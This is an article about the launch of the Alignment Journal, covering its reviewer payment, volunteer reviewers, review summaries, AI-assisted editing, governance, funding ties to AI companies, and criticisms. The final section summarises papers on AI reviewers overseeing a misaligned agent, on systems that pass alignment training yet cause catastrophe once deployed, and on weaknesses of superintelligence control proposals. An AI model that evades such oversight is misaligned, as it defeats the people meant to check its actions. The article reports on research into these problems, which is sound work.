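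Payment also affects who agrees to review. Employees of some government bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, usually can't accept it, and neither can many foreign students on education visas. The journal plans to let them choose a charity to receive the money instead, but the founders admit that this is a weaker incentive. A few hundred dollars means more to an independent researcher than to a well-paid employee of an AI company, so independents may do a larger share of the reviewing.

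Researchers elsewhere are having the same argument. *Beyond Visibility* (Tavella, Fairhurst and Lima, 2026) reports on an October discussion among 39 people interested in scholarly publishing. Participants wanted some reward for reviewing, but their suggestions ranged from paying all reviewers to giving certificates to the most active ones.

### Volunteers and public summaries

The editors announce each paper that passes initial editorial screening and let anyone volunteer to review it. The established journal SciPost Physics has a similar system. Volunteers are likely to care about the subject, which should make their reviews more thorough, but they may also be the author's friends or rivals, or people who already think the approach is promising. Editors check volunteers' expertise as they would any other reviewer's, and the founders think any resulting bias is probably smaller than when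 authors suggest reviewers, as many journals allow.

When the journal announces that a paper is under review but never publishes it, anyone can infer that the editors rejected it or the authors withdrew it. Machine learning researchers may not mind, since several of their conferences already make rejections public. Mathematicians and philosophers from fields where rejection is private might mind, and the journal particularly wants to attract them.

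The journal made the summaries used at ODYSSEY a regular feature. One reviewer writes each summary and may draw on the whole review discussion. The instructions for ODYSSEY told reviewers to describe particular faults and avoid an overall verdict, so that readers could make up their own minds. If the authors dislike the summary and can't get it changed, they can only withdraw the paper.

That remedy probably softens the summaries, because nobody wants to lose a paper after months of work and the editor will look for wording that the authors will accept. The summary may also reflect one reviewer's opinion more than the whole discussion. The founders considered having editors write the summary, but decided that a reviewer would know the paper better, and they don't pay editors.

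The journal will not publish summaries of the papers it rejects. The founders proposed to publish reviewers' names by default once the journal accepts a paper, but to keep the review discussion confidential. A reviewer who persuades the editor to reject a good paper for a bad reason would therefore stay anonymous, as the founders admit. The journal proposed in 2021 would have had no anonymous reviewers.

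### AI in the editorial process

Authors and reviewers may use AI freely and remain responsible for what they submit. The editors plan to use it too. In an April post, the Alignment Journal's founders described a system that would look for mistakes an editor can quickly confirm. At first it would only inform the editor. If it proved accurate, it could later return a flagged paper to its authors before any editor saw it, with an invitation to fix the problems and resubmit. The founders also want language models to suggest reviewers in distant fields, since a bad suggestion wastes only a moment of the editor's time.

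Their plans drew on a large trial at AAAI's 2026 conference, where each of 22,977 submissions received a clearly labelled AI review with no score. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, especially finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was novel or important. Only 13.8 percent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

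If the same is true at the Alignment Journal, software could do much of the checking for correctness, leaving people to judge insight and value. The founders plan to show reviewers an AI report only after the reviewers have filed their own, so that the AI report doesn't frame the discussion.

### Which proposals survived to launch

Most of the April proposals were still in place in October.

| Proposed in April | In September and October |
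|---|---|
| Payment for reviewers | Kept, with a bonus for early reviews, but the home page gives no amounts |
| A reviewer's summary with each paper | Kept, under the name "review summary" |
| Volunteer reviewers | Kept |
| Submission at any time | Kept, after a first stage by invitation |
| Archival status | Kept, though authors may submit substantial extensions of conference papers |
| Awards for outstanding papers | Absent from the September rules and the home page |

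The awards could be important even though the rules don't mention them. In April the founders considered setting a modest bar for acceptance and using prizes to mark the best work. They warned that editors would then decide who gets most of the prestige, through a process that authors would find harder to see or appeal.

### Who controls the journal

Eight senior editors decide all scholarly questions for the Alignment Journal, while Riedel and MacKinlay run operations and draft policies. The senior editors also approve and remove senior editors, and they decide by consensus until they adopt a formal system. For most papers, a senior editor recruits an action editor to run the review and then supervises. Authors can appeal to the full board, and complaints against an editor can go to an ombudsman from the separate advisory board.

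Consensus gives each senior editor nearly a veto, which protects the journal from a sudden takeover but could make the scope hard to widen. Appeals go to the colleagues of the person who supervised the original decision. This is common at small journals, and there may be nobody else competent to hear the appeal.

The board has more academic standing than sceptics expected in 2021. One of them wanted to wait until about three professors from top universities had committed. The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Van Roy. One adviser, Jacob Tsimerman, won a 2026 Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

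Several members have ties to AI companies. Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Rudner is chief scientist of Vijil, a smaller AI company. When the journal announced the seven advisers, Tsimerman worked at OpenAI, and Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna worked at Google DeepMind. Aaronson, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI earlier. Only Vince Conitzer's biography mentions no job at an AI company. The share of advisers with company ties is higher than the share of board members with tobacco ties that Velicer and colleagues found at *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, but the Alignment Journal's advisers don't normally handle papers.

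The scope also limits how much a company could gain from the journal. A theorem about agents in general rarely makes one product look safer than another. Because the editors desk-reject plain evaluations, a developer can't use the journal to publish flattering test results about its own model. The same rule excludes outsiders' critical results, which benefits developers, though nothing suggests that the editors adopted it for that reason. The risk of a conflict of interest is greater for the studies of misalignment in frontier systems that the editors do want, since an editor might have to handle a paper about their own employer's model. The September announcement provides for an ombudsman but has no specific rule for this case.

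The journal's money comes from people concerned about AI risk. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added some support. Much of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. NTT Research, Riedel's employer, contributes in kind. It belongs to a Japanese telecommunications group that develops its own language models. The journal's legal parent is Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that also runs ILIAD and a research fellowship. The founders expect to set up an independent non-profit later.

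One reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered money in the hope of making capability evaluations more prestigious. Riedel thought the money wouldn't justify the risk that the journal would become biased or look biased. If the journal did accept it, employees of the company would have to disclose the connection in their papers, and the journal would need rules to keep its editors and reviewers impartial. Riedel was more open to personal donations from current or former employees, many of whom were likely to become philanthropists. However, a donor who holds shares in a company can have much the same interests as the company. Riedel's reply was in a comment thread and doesn't bind the board.

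### Complaints about narrowness and tone

The philosopher who asked about scope thought that most key questions about aligning very capable AI are philosophical, and wanted room for work that was still unclear even to its author. Riedel said there was no point in starting a journal that excluded important work, and asked for examples of philosophy papers it ought to publish. The September rules list moral philosophy as a welcome subject, so the editors did make some room for philosophy. But conceptual arguments must still be precise enough to be wrong, a requirement that exploratory philosophy often doesn't meet.

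Another reader thought "theoretical AI safety" would be a more accurate name for the journal, because much of the research the founders described, such as work on which kinds of AI are harmless whatever their values, isn't about alignment. A narrow name on a broader journal could confuse a hiring committee, much as the melanoma paper in AAAI's alignment track might.

The most serious gap may be replication. When asked, the founders said they had no plans to publish repetitions of earlier experiments because they wanted to begin with a tight, theoretical scope. The September rules invite refutations of published results, so a team that repeats an important experiment can submit its work if it gets a different answer, but probably not if it confirms the original. The journal will therefore do little to encourage the independent checks that Navaie wants when a paper's main claim is experimental.

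A reader also asked about judging experiments by their design before the results are known, which stops journals from favouring exciting findings. Riedel thought this was a low priority for theoretical work. Riedel conceded that authors everywhere report results selectively, but argued that they could avoid one journal's requirement to register their plans in advance by publishing in another.

A reader complained that the tone of the announcement suited LessWrong's users more than academics, and listed phrases such as "key bets" and "counterfactually positive impact". Riedel answered that this was just how the founders talked, and promised more conventional language. The September rules do read like those of an ordinary academic journal, but the October announcement still uses a phrase more familiar to charities and their funders than to mathematicians, in a section called "Theory of change".

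### The first papers under review

On October 22, the day the Alignment Journal opened to everyone, its home page showed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and two of the papers had no reviewers yet.

Three of the papers centre on theorems. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* asks when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI agent's actions, even if no reviewer fully shares the owner's aims. Suppose the owner cares equally about speed and safety, one reviewer cares only about speed, and another only about safety. If both must approve and both report honestly, every approved action is at least as good as the default in both respects, so the owner is never worse off. If the rule tolerates one objection, the speed reviewer could approve a dangerous action alone. With two reviewers of each kind,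 the same rule protects the owner, because at least one of each must approve. The paper proves a general version of this condition and tests it with existing models, though the proof doesn't depend on those models.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives conditions under which a system could pass idealised alignment training and still cause a catastrophe once deployed. *General Agents Contain World Models* extends an earlier theorem that anyone can reconstruct an approximate model of the environment by querying a sufficiently capable and general agent. The original theorem covered agents that observe their whole environment and never act at random, and the new version drops both conditions. This second paper will show how the editors apply the value criterion to a careful extension of a known result.

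The other submission, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, surveys the weaknesses of 23 proposed ways to control superintelligent AI. It passed desk review, where the journal declines surveys without deep synthesis. The proposals it covers include debate, which Irving and Christiano helped to invent, and the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine learns what a person wants, which Hadfield-Menell helped to develop. The submission had two of the three reviewers it needed.
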